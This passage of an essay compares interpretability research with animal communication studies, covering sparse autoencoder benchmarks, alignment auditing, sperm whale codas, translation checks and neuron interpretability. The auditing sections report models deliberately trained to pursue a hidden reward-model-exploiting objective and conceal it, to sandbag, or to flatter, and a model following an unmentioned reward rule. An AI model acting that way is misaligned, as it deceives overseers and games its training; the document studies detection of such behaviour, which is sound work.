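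| Design | Features recovered when all are equally common | Features recovered when some are much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

In the more realistic setting, where some features are much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three of them missed more than 90 per cent of the features. Researchers would often take 71 per cent as a sign of success.

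Both results are possible because some features are active far more often than others. The most common were active in about one activation in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. By my calculation, the most common 8 per cent accounted for more than half of all feature activity. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well by learning the common features and approximating the rest. This is a problem for anyone looking for a rare feature, such as one that is active only when a model is deceiving someone.

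TopK did best, probably because it always activates the same number of features, while the other designs let the number vary. In this test, the number of planted features active at once averaged 20 and did not vary much. TopK's advantage might be smaller on real text if some passages need many more features than others.

Artificial data can also be harder to decode than real data. If k features with random directions are active in D dimensions, their overlaps produce noise of roughly √(k/D) relative to the strength of one feature. In this test that is √(20/100), or about 0.45, which is a lot of interference. But TopK scored nearly perfectly when the features were equally common, so the problem was solvable.

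*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and less crowded test, with 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. About 34 are active at once, so the same formula gives noise of about 0.21. The features also depend on each other. For instance, "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" cannot be active at the same time.

None of the tested designs recovered the planted features perfectly. The Matryoshka design, whose first few features must roughly reconstruct the activations on their own, found the planted features best but reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit, which picks its features one at a time, reconstructed the activations well without learning the planted features, by using the accidental overlaps between them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports more generally that autoencoders usually cannot recover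 every planted feature unless very few are active at once.

Researchers can also use known features to test the benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes how to do this with the SynthSAEBench data. Researchers train a range of autoencoders, score them with the usual benchmarks, and check whether those that recovered the planted features better score higher. They could not make this comparison on a real language model, because nobody has a list of its true features.

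### Finding a hidden objective

In the tests so far, the people running the decoder usually knew the answer, which could have influenced their choices. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by giving a model a hidden objective and asking teams of researchers to find it.

The secret concerned *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. The team invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a language model on fake documents describing them. They then rewarded the language model for exploiting some of these mistakes. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The team then trained it not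 to reveal this aim.

Four teams had three days to investigate the model, knowing only that something was wrong with it. Three teams could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing its objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

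With only four teams, this is little more than a case study. It also does not show that the successful teams succeeded because of interpretability, since they also had the training data, including the fake documents about reward models. A model that developed a bad objective by accident would probably not have learned it from documents that state it explicitly.

Later studies used AI agents as auditors, which makes it possible to repeat the test many times. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave the same model to an auditing agent, which found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. The rate rose to 42 per cent when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations.

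*AuditBench* (2026) extends this to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery and secret political loyalties. An auditing agent did best with tools that used other models to write varied questions for the model being tested. Tools that examined the inside of the model sometimes helped, but less. Some tools worked well when researchers tested them alone but did not help the agent find the hidden behaviour, so a decoder can apparently produce the right clue without the agent recognising it.

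A test of auditors also needs some models with no hidden objective, or an auditor who always reports one would get a perfect score. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor, Sid Black and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests of ability. A second team could not reliably tell these from the normal ones. Its most effective technique was to train the models briefly on a correct answer. This restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the normal models too.

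### Are planted answers too easy to find?

All these tests are useful only if decoders work on planted structures much as they do on learned ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer some evidence that they do. On their artificial data, autoencoders showed several patterns that researchers had already observed on language models. For example, Matryoshka autoencoders do well on language model benchmarks despite poor reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit autoencoders reconstruct well but do poorly on the benchmarks.

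This is encouraging, since unrelated systems would be unlikely to rank the designs the same way by chance. But the patterns were already known when the two researchers made the artificial data, and they had to choose how common, correlated and crowded to make the features. It would be more convincing if they used the artificial data to predict a new ranking, then confirmed it on a language model.

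They also argue that autoencoders that fail on this data are unlikely to work on real models, because the data is built to match autoencoders' assumption that activations are sums of feature directions. I mostly agree, but real features may be easier to find in some ways. The planted directions are close to random, whereas a language model might give related features related directions, which could help a decoder find them.

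The evidence on models with hidden behaviours is more worrying. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on a narrow topic. They ran each model and its original version on unrelated text, then subtracted the original's activations from the trained model's. Adding this difference to the trained model's activations made it write text resembling its narrow training data. So the training had left a trace that a simple method could read, even when the model was processing unrelated text.

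If planted behaviours generally leave such marks, an auditor could succeed by detecting recent narrow training, without any method for finding objectives. The marks largely disappeared when the team mixed ordinary text into the narrow training data, which suggests a way to make the test harder while still knowing the answer.

AuditBench provides direct evidence that the way a behaviour is planted in a model affects how hard the model is to audit. Models that learned a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that learned it from examples. More thorough training against confessing also made models harder to audit. The same decoder can therefore look good or bad depending on how the behaviour was planted.

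Researchers could use this variation to estimate how well a decoder will transfer. They could develop it on models that learned from documents, then test it on models that learned from examples, with ordinary text mixed into the training. If its success rate fell from 80 to 20 per cent, the 80 per cent would be a poor guide to its performance on a model whose objective nobody planted.

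## Decoding without interaction: sperm whales and tests of coherence

Sperm whales are hard to study with most of the methods described so far, because they spend much of their time far below the surface and researchers can't train them to sort recordings for food. They communicate with *codas*, series of clicks that last less than two seconds. Whales exchange codas in duets and choruses, and seem to learn them from each other. Researchers can describe the structure of codas in detail but know little about what individual codas mean. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a decoding without interacting with the whales.

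### What researchers know about codas

Biologists sort codas into types by the number and timing of their clicks. A 1+1+3 coda, for example, has two separate clicks followed by a group of three. One clan in the eastern Caribbean has about 22 types, but the two most common make up 65 per cent of its recorded codas.

In *Contextual and Combinatorial Structure in Sperm Whale Vocalisations* (2024), Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues described finer variation in codas, which they broke down into rhythm (the relative spacing of the clicks), tempo (the total duration), rubato (small changes in duration from one coda to the next) and ornamentation (an extra click). Whales often use at least 143 combinations of these features, according to *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (Quintanilha, Virnelli and Zhang, 2026).

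That is the number of forms whales produce, not the number of meanings they convey. A person could say "hello" in 143 distinguishable ways by varying speed, pitch and loudness, and each would still be a greeting.

The best-supported function of codas is to signal identity. In earlier work described by Quintanilha and colleagues, the timing of one common five-click coda identified the caller 73 to 83 per cent of the time among whales in its own family unit, but 46 per cent of the time when the researchers pooled several units. Recording conditions can inflate such results. Quintanilha and colleagues' best classifier for individuals scored 0.72 out of 1 when they split the codas at random, and 0.26 when they kept codas from the same date together. The two tests covered different sets of whales, so recording conditions may not explain the whole drop.

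### Do sperm whales have vowels?

Each click contains many frequencies. Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025), in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, report that the clicks in some codas have one strong frequency peak and those in others have two. They call these a-codas and i-codas, after human vowels with similar patterns. In some codas the peaks also rise or fall from click to click, which they compare to diphthongs such as the "oy" in "boy". Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues (2026), in *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels*, add that a-codas are generally longer than i-codas and that the "vowel" interacts with the traditional coda type.

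Luke Rendell, who studies sperm whales at the University of St Andrews, suspects that the reported pattern is a recording artefact. He explains in Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new* that each click is several sounds in a row, which can create ripples in a recording that look much like the pattern. Gašper Beguš replied that the team had found the same pattern in codas that other laboratories recorded with different equipment, though it had not yet published that work.

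Using different equipment would rule out a fault in one type of recorder, but the pattern could still depend on the direction from which a recorder picks up the click. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *How articulate are the whales* argues against this because whales can produce clicks with different patterns too quickly to have turned in between. Recording the same coda from several directions at once would be a more direct test. If it looked like an a-coda from the front and an i-coda from the side, the two categories would not describe the coda itself.

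Even if whales control these patterns, the patterns need not mean anything. English speakers regularly make the vowel in "bead" longer than the one in "beat", but the extra length has no meaning of its own. National Geographic's *Sperm whale speech has human-like 'vowels'* describes the whales' patterns as deliberate and presumably full of meaning.

To find out whether the vowels matter to whales, researchers could play them two codas with the same timing but different vowels. Rendell told Science News that there was no evidence of whales responding to the new pattern. He and Hal Whitehead published *Coda Playbacks to Sperm Whales in Chilean Waters* in 2005, before Sharma's or Beguš's descriptions, so they could not have designed the experiment to test either one. In another playback, adult male sperm whales broke off their dives and gathered together when they heard killer whale calls, which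 is evidence about how they respond to predators rather than to codas.

### Interpreting a network to study whales

The idea of looking for vowels came from studying a neural network. In *Approaching an Unknown Communication System by Latent Space Exploration and Causal Inference*, Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023) trained a network called a generator to imitate codas, then examined which properties of codas it had learned to control.

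The generator turns 95 random numbers, the "noise", and a code of five numbers, called bits, into a short piece of audio. A second network learns to distinguish the generated audio from 2,209 real codas. A third receives only the generated audio and learns to recover the code from it. The generator therefore has to produce realistic codas in which the code makes a detectable difference, but the training doesn't specify what the five bits should control.

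After training, the team raised one bit at a time while keeping the others at zero. Within the range used in training, from −1 to 1, each bit affected several properties. The team therefore went as high as 12.5, hoping that each bit's main effect would dominate. It used the same 2,500 noise samples at every setting and calculated the average effect

effect(t) = (1/N) × Σ [Yᵢ(t) − Yᵢ(t′)]

Here Yᵢ(t) is the number of clicks that noise sample i produces when the bit is set to t, t′ is a baseline setting, and N is 2,500. If a sample gives five clicks at the baseline and seven when the bit is set to 10, its effect is 2.

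For each bit, the table shows the average change in the number of clicks when that bit rises by 1, and the property the team concluded it controls.

| Bit | Change in clicks, −1 to 12.5 | Change in clicks, 1 to 12.5 | Proposed main property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.028 | −0.082 | Average frequency of the clicks |
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.079 | Number, spacing and regularity of clicks |
| 2 | −0.039 | −0.087 | None found |
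| 3 | −0.007 | −0.038 | Variation in frequency between clicks |
| 4 | −0.046 | −0.083 | None found |

Only bit 1 added clicks, but above the training range three other bits removed about as many. The team's conclusion depends on the shape of the curves. The effect of bit 1 kept growing, while the effects of the other bits levelled off.

Raising bit 1 also brought the clicks closer together and made their spacing more regular, in codas of every length from 2 to 11 clicks. Real codas with many clicks also tend to be regular, but the training set contained only four- and five-click types. The team concluded that the generator had learned a property of codas it was never trained on. The click-counting program may have contributed to this result, because generated audio gets noisier at extreme settings, and when noise makes the count ambiguous, the program chooses the most evenly spaced option.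 But raising the other bits did not consistently make spacing more regular, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

These experiments are good evidence about the generator because the team changed one number, held everything else fixed and measured the result. A second network, with six code bits, also encoded the number of clicks mainly in one bit. However, the clearest effects appear only at settings never used in training, so they resemble an animal's response to an alarm call played far too loudly.

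The evidence about whales is much weaker. Training rewards the generator for using any property that varies between recordings and is easy to detect. If half the recordings had come from a noisier device, one bit might well have controlled background noise. The finding that click number matters is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the team had selected five coda types that biologists define by click number and timing.

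The result on frequency is more interesting, because researchers had not considered average frequency a meaningful property of codas. When the team followed this up in real recordings, it found the vowel-like patterns, so the generator had led to a successful prediction. But this does not answer Rendell's objection, because a generator trained on recordings with artefacts would learn to reproduce the artefacts.

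### Translating without parallel text

Translation programs usually learn from texts that people have already translated, and no such texts exist for whales. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) analyses how a program might learn to translate without them. It starts from the fact that some English sentences are far more plausible than others. For example, GPT-3 assigned "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times the probability of "The calf nursed from its father". A translator that keeps producing sentences as implausible as the second is probably wrong.

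Suppose x₁ to xₘ are recorded messages, f is a possible translator, and ρ(y) is the plausibility of an English text y. The method chooses the f that maximises

ρ(f(x₁)) × ρ(f(x₂)) × … × ρ(f(xₘ))

The paper illustrates this with three Welsh sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". Suppose we know from English texts that sharks eat sharks, sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring and herring eat small crustaceans. "Bwytaodd" is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only "siarc" appears twice in one sentence, which fits "shark". "Eog" must then be salmon, and "bennog" herring.

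Goldwasser and colleagues generalised this example to random networks of facts. They proved that, with 99 per cent probability, the chosen translator's error rate is at most a constant times

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)

English has words for n things, and the source language has words for r of them. The average number of facts about each thing is d, and α measures how far the two languages agree on the facts, from 0 to 1. Recording more messages increases m, which shrinks only the second term. The first term depends on d and α, and if α halves, d has to be four times as large to compensate. Because a larger d shrinks the first term, a complex communication system may be easier to translate than a simple one.

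The proof assumes that the right translator is among the candidates and that the plausibility measure suits what whales talk about. Whales might communicate largely about things they perceive through echolocation, for which English has few words. The team tested this model only on artificial languages with about ten things to name. The theory suggests that translation without parallel text is possible in principle, but it does not show researchers how to check a particular translator.

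### ShufflEval

*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposed such a check, called ShufflEval. Researchers divide a conversation into segments, such as each whale's turn, and translate each segment separately. A language model then compares the translations in their original order with the same translations shuffled, and picks the more coherent version.

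For a translation T with segments t₁ to tₖ, the loss is

ℓ(T) = 1/(k! − 1) × Σ ρ(t₁…tₖ, shuffled version)

The sum covers every order except the original, and this ρ is 1 if the judge picks the shuffled version and 0 otherwise. Three segments have five other orders. If the judge picks the original over four of them, the loss is 0.2, and the ShufflEval score is 1 minus the loss, or 0.8. Long conversations have too many orders to try, so the team sampled ten and had the judge compare each with the original twice, swapping which came first.

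A translator that invents its output should score about 0.5. Paradise and colleagues give the example of a Wikipedia article about a railway line in Patna, written in Santali, an Indian language. When GPT-3.5 translated the whole article at once, it produced a fluent essay about people living among wild animals, which someone who couldn't read Santali might have believed. When it translated one paragraph at a time, it produced paragraphs about forest fires, a revolt against the British, a thirsty crow and a man who lies to a tiger. It translated each paragraph without access to the previous one, so it could not make its inventions follow from each other. The paragraphs make little sense in any order, so the judge can only guess.

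### How well does ShufflEval work?

The team had 15 OpenAI models translate 100 Wikipedia articles in ten languages with little online text. It compared the ShufflEval scores with scores that GPT-4 gave the translations after seeing the English version of each article. The correlation was 0.54 across all 1,500 pairs of article and translator, 0.96 when the team averaged the scores for each translator, and 0.86 when it averaged them for each language. For ten languages that GPT-5 had invented, the correlation was 0.78 when averaged by translator and 0.94 when averaged by language.

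ShufflEval is therefore better at ranking translators than at judging a single translation. Even the ranking may have been easy to get right, since the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and many other tests of ability would probably rank them similarly. For the invented languages, the translators also received long descriptions of the grammar and culture. No translator had to decipher a completely unknown language, as a translator of whale communication would.

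Paradise and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. The most important is that some signals may have no meaningful order. Cows might exchange "I'm here. Where are you?" many times, and even a perfect translation would then score 0.5. Conversely, a very incomplete translation can get a perfect score. If each segment began with a number, a translator could get a perfect score by translating only the numbers. The method also works only if researchers can divide the signals into segments and translate each one by itself.

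The problem with numbers is more general. Suppose whales' codas get quieter as the whales drift apart, and a false translator turns loud codas into greetings, medium ones into small talk and quiet ones into farewells. Its translations would make more sense in order than shuffled, even though it had decoded only loudness. A score above 0.5 therefore shows that the output preserves something about the sequence, but not necessarily its meaning.

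### The cost of listening and of experimenting

Paradise and colleagues also argue that recordings may be a cheaper way to learn a translator than experiments. Suppose n experiments identify the best translator in some family, each providing b bits of information about which one it is. An observation costs a fraction ε of what an experiment costs, and the researchers who only observe spend 1/c of the experimental budget. With at least 99 per cent probability, their translator's loss exceeds that of the best one by no more than

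√(εc × (3b/2 + 10/n))

In the team's example, an observation costs 1/2,400 as much as an experiment, the observers have a quarter of the budget, and each experiment provides one bit. The observers can then afford 600 observations for every experiment. If n is large, the extra loss is at most about √(6/2,400), or 0.05. If the cost ratio were 1/100, the limit would be about 0.24, which is large given that random guessing has a loss of 0.5.

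The bound applies to whatever loss researchers choose. With ShufflEval, it guarantees only a translator that scores nearly as well as possible on ShufflEval, and a loudness decoder could do that. The team also lists cases in which interaction may still be valuable, including fine distinctions and counterfactual questions. Playback experiments, for example, are designed to test whether a whale would respond to a coda when its usual cause is absent.

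### Describing activations in words

Interpretability researchers now have a similar problem with models that describe activations in English. An *activation oracle* answers questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers can train it on questions with known answers, but must then trust it on the rest.

A *natural language autoencoder* learns without known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one made of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only z and tries to rebuild h. Training minimises the average of

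‖h − reconstruction from z‖²

This resembles translating a message into English and back to check that nothing is lost. The team reports how much of the variation in activations the reconstructions capture, on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. For three Claude models, the score was between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable English, so the team first trained both models on summaries of passages, in which Claude guessed what a model reading the passage might be thinking about. The team also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. To check whether the models were using a private code, the team paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled their bullet points. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so they seem to depend on the ordinary meaning of the words.

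There is good evidence that the descriptions contain useful information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave them to agents auditing the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden objective, and the agents could find the objective without access to the training data. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essayist. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text.

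A common objection is that a verbalizer might merely reconstruct the nearby text and comment on that. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a set of models that helps to test this, each of which has learned to hint at a different secret word without using it. All the models get the same prompt, so a verbalizer that names the right word before a model begins its answer must have found it in the activation. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions of similar models mentioned the secret word most often at the start of the answer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) instead keeps a list of candidate descriptions fixed, swaps the activation, and measures whether the ranking changes.

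### Can false descriptions pass?

A description can be useful even if many of its statements are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports how often claims made by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 were true. The figure was about 64 per cent for claims about the theme of a text, 28 per cent for claims about people and other entities, and 24 per cent for claims about details.

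The post also tests whether false descriptions can produce good reconstructions. The experimenters trained two autoencoders in the usual way on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's ordinary guesses. The other started from statements that Claude had been told to make related to the text but false. Another model then judged the autoencoders' claims.

| Starting descriptions | Final reconstruction score | True claims before reconstruction training | True claims after it |
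|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders rebuilt the activations almost equally well, although 99.3 per cent of the second one's claims were false. Even the ordinary one's claims were true less often as its reconstructions improved. Both had much lower rates of true claims than the autoencoder for Opus 4.6, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models.

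One explanation is that a few true details account for most of the score. Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when told to write only false statements, and another autoencoder, trained on just the paragraph about the last word, scored 0.67. The false statements may also have varied with the text in a consistent way. If a verbalizer always wrote "a book about cooking" for texts about exercise, the reconstructor could learn that the phrase meant exercise.

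A further experiment supports both explanations. The experimenters added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting description, and training soon removed it, because a sentence that is the same in every description does not help the reconstructor. A false statement can help the reconstructor, so training may keep it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify an activation. The description may still be false, just as "the man drinking a martini" can pick out the right guest at a party even if his glass contains water.

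Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the difference between identifying an activation and describing it correctly. He gave the reconstructor several descriptions and checked which one produced an activation closest to the real one. The real description beat descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. He then changed one claim in the real description to something the conversation did not support, while keeping the text fluent. The real description beat these altered versions only 60.2 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, so the result is compatible with guessing.

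This test had only 35 cases, and it treated the verbalizer's own description as true. If the claim Denamganaï altered was already false, there was no reason to expect a better reconstruction from the original version. The result still shows that the reconstructor is a poor test of individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found something similar by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were true.

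More training on reconstruction will not necessarily help. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on all their tests improved early in training, but some later fell even as reconstruction kept improving, including those on a test of whether descriptions revealed the methods a model used to solve maths problems. A verbalizer could also reconstruct well by copying out the text, which would reveal nothing about how the model was processing it.

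### Would shuffling catch them?

Shuffling the points within one description would not be a good test, because they are usually separate observations with no natural order, like the cows' calls. Shuffling descriptions between activations is a better test, since it would expose a verbalizer that ignored its input. But Denamganaï's 320 successes show that descriptions can easily pass that test without being reliable about details.

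The closest equivalent of ShufflEval would be to take the activations at successive points in a text, describe each one without access to the others, then ask a judge whether the descriptions make more sense in their original order than when shuffled. Invented descriptions with no connection to the activations would score about 0.5. But the autoencoder trained on false statements would probably do well, because it tends to quote the last word it has processed. A judge could put "the", "sky", "is" and "blue" in order and ignore everything else. Removing the quoted words would make the test harder, but false descriptions that follow the changing topic could still pass.

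A more demanding test would compare descriptions that differ in one claim, as Denamganaï did, but use claims that someone has checked independently. He also proposes training verbalizers to favour true descriptions over false ones that differ in one claim. Bazzani and Mossing instead had a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones. This reduced false claims when they used it briefly at the end of training. When they used it throughout, the descriptions became vague, which makes false claims easier to avoid.

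A judge can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but to check a claim about why the model gave an answer, researchers need to change something and observe the result. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a rule that rewarded even numbers. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The verbalizer's descriptions indicated that the model knew about the reward, but a misreading of "odd" as "even" would have been an equally coherent explanation. When the team removed the rule, the model always gave an odd number, which is hard to explain as a misreading.

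## Whether a signal or an activation has one correct reading

Claude Opus 4.6 either misread "odd" as "even" or did not, so removing the rule from the prompt could settle the question. Other disagreements are harder to settle. Biologists can agree about every recording and every playback and still count different numbers of call types, or disagree about whether a call carries information at all. Interpretability researchers can run the same interventions on the same network and infer different algorithms from the results. More validation will not resolve such a dispute if neither side is wrong.

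### How many call types does a species have?

Compiling a dictionary of calls means assuming that a species has a definite number of them, but in many primates one call grades into the next. In *Characterizing Vocal Repertoires* (2015), Philip Wadewitz, Julia Fischer and colleagues described 912 calls of wild chacma baboons with sets of 9, 38 or 118 acoustic measurements and sorted them with standard clustering programs. The results depended on which set of measurements they used, and none of the programs gave strong support for a particular number of call types. The team preferred a "fuzzy" method, in which a call can belong mostly to one type and partly to another.

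Clustering programs find groups even where there are none. Suppose calls differ only in pitch, and every pitch between a lower and an upper limit is equally common. Cutting this range into k equal parts accounts for a share of the variation in pitch equal to

1 − 1/k²

Sorting the calls into two types would account for 75 per cent of the variation, three types for 89 per cent and four for 94 per cent. Each of these groupings looks like a good description, although the calls have no natural divisions.

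The categories that animals hear may differ from the ones they produce. In *Context-Dependent Categorical Perception in a Songbird* (2015), Robert Lachlan and Stephen Nowicki studied three related notes in the songs of swamp sparrows, which they called short, intermediate and long. The birds treated the intermediate note as short when it came at the beginning of a syllable and as long when it came at the end. Swamp sparrows therefore sing three types of note but seem to hear only two, with a boundary that shifts with the note's position. The number of types depends on whether a biologist classifies the notes by how the birds sing them or by how they hear them.

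### Neurons or learned features?

Interpretability researchers disagree about units too. In 2023, Anthropic argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. In an image model, for example, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. This explanation was the main reason for training sparse autoencoders.

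But the person who trains a sparse autoencoder also chooses how many features it can learn. A small autoencoder might have one feature for dogs while a larger one has separate features for poodles and terriers, and neither would be wrong.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that researchers had given up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

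These figures depend on what counts as one job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and regards it as ordinary growth. Another neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines, so it has one job if we ignore the weak activations and perhaps three if we don't. Cammarata also says that the figures depend on how jobs are counted, and thinks why things share a neuron matters more than the score.

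That is reasonable, but someone who tries hard enough can connect almost any two ideas. To test whether such connections explain anything, researchers could ask people to explain pairs of topics from real neurons mixed with random pairs, without telling them which are which.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, avoid some of this difficulty by looking at what a neuron contributes to the output. A neuron can only add or subtract multiples of one fixed list of numbers, whatever activates it. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled.

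One of their examples, a neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the text that activates this neuron doesn't mention John. The program and the evangelist share only the name, so the neuron could be said to have one meaning or two. The name matters for predicting the next word, so "adds John" is a good label for the neuron's effect but a poor one for the topics that activate it.

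Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also acknowledge that whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on what counts as a single concept. They instead describe neurons by their role in the computation. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the neurons they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They conclude that a neuron matters mostly when it is strongly active, which is also when a short description fits it best.

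Even this way of counting leaves room for dispute. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9 per cent increase in 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. For each word or piece of a word, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons, or about 14,000, and the largest needed 21.5 per cent, or about 286,000. Someone reading all the neurons behind a prediction therefore has about twenty times as many to read in the largest model. These results do not test Cammarata's 90 per cent estimate.

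Other comparisons don't clearly favour either unit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoder features do. But in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) start from the view that each neuron contributes to several features. In practice, the better unit may depend on the task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered models about as well as trained methods.

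### Do signals carry information or influence receivers?

Even if researchers agreed on the units, they would still need to settle what it is for a unit to mean something. Rendall and Owren, who explained vervet alarms by arousal, argued more generally with Michael Ryan in *What Do Animal Signals Mean?* (2009) that biologists had borrowed "information" from human language without defining it. Callers and listeners often have different interests, so natural selection should favour calls that influence listeners to the caller's advantage. On this view, researchers should study how a sound affects the listener's senses and emotions, and need not ask what it is about.

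Ryan's work on frogs supports the case for influence. Male túngara frogs add low "chucks" to their calls, and females prefer calls that have them. Males of a related species do not make chucks, but when Ryan's team added túngara chucks to their calls, females of that species preferred the altered calls to the normal ones. These females could not have learned that chucks indicate anything about their males. The chucks seem to work because of how the females' hearing already responds.

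Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney, Julia Fischer and colleagues replied in *The Central Importance of Information in Studies of Animal Communication* (2010). They treat information as whatever reduces a listener's uncertainty and argue that the physical properties of a call cannot explain how flexibly animals respond.

An earlier experiment by Cheney, Seyfarth and Joan Silk shows why. They played baboons a low-ranking female's grunts followed by a high-ranking female's fearful barks. Normally, the lower-ranking female barks in fear when a dominant one approaches her and grunts. For comparison, they added grunts from a third female who outranked both, which could explain the barks. The baboons responded more strongly to the sequence without the third female, even though it contained fewer calls. This is hard to explain by the arousing effect of the sounds, but easy to explain if listeners recognise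 the callers and know their ranks.

The two views are also more compatible than the argument suggests. Fork-tailed drongos, African birds that often feed near meerkats, sometimes give false alarm calls and take the food that fleeing meerkats drop. The drongo's call works by influencing meerkats, but they would probably stop fleeing if alarm calls never accompanied real predators. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino combines the two views by describing animal communication as influence by means of information.

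Network researchers can measure the information a signal carries separately from its influence. The messages that Lowe and colleagues studied carried information about the sender's next action but had almost no influence on the receiver. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Mingjie Sun and colleagues describe the reverse case, a few enormous activations that stay nearly constant whatever the input. They therefore carry almost no information about the text, yet setting them to zero badly damages the model. A probe that finds nothing in them and an intervention that suggests they are essential would both be correct.

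### Problems with functional reference

To be functionally referential, a call must both be specific to an event and evoke a fitting response by itself. Brandon Wheeler and Julia Fischer criticised this combination in *Functionally Referential Signals* (2012), whose subtitle calls functional reference "a promising paradigm whose time has passed". Fischer had defended the use of "information" two years earlier, so one can accept that calls are informative and still reject functional reference.

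Wheeler and Fischer object that the concept of functional reference combines two different abilities, producing calls and understanding them. Monkeys have little control over the structure of their calls, but they learn a great deal about the calls they hear. The concept also excludes most calls, because most occur in several situations. Tufted capuchin monkeys, for instance, give a "hiccup" call to snakes and cats, but also when no predator is present. Listeners can still respond sensibly to such a call if they combine it with other evidence.

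Probability theory shows how this could work:

odds of a snake after the call = odds before the call × P(call | snake) / P(call | no snake)

In an invented example, the call is ten times as likely when there is a snake as when there isn't. During a squabble high in a fruit tree, the call might raise the odds of a snake from 1 to 1,000 to 1 to 100, and a listener could reasonably ignore it. On the forest floor, the same call might raise the odds from 1 to 20 to 1 to 2, and jumping would be wise. The sensible response differs even though the call multiplies the odds by ten in both cases.

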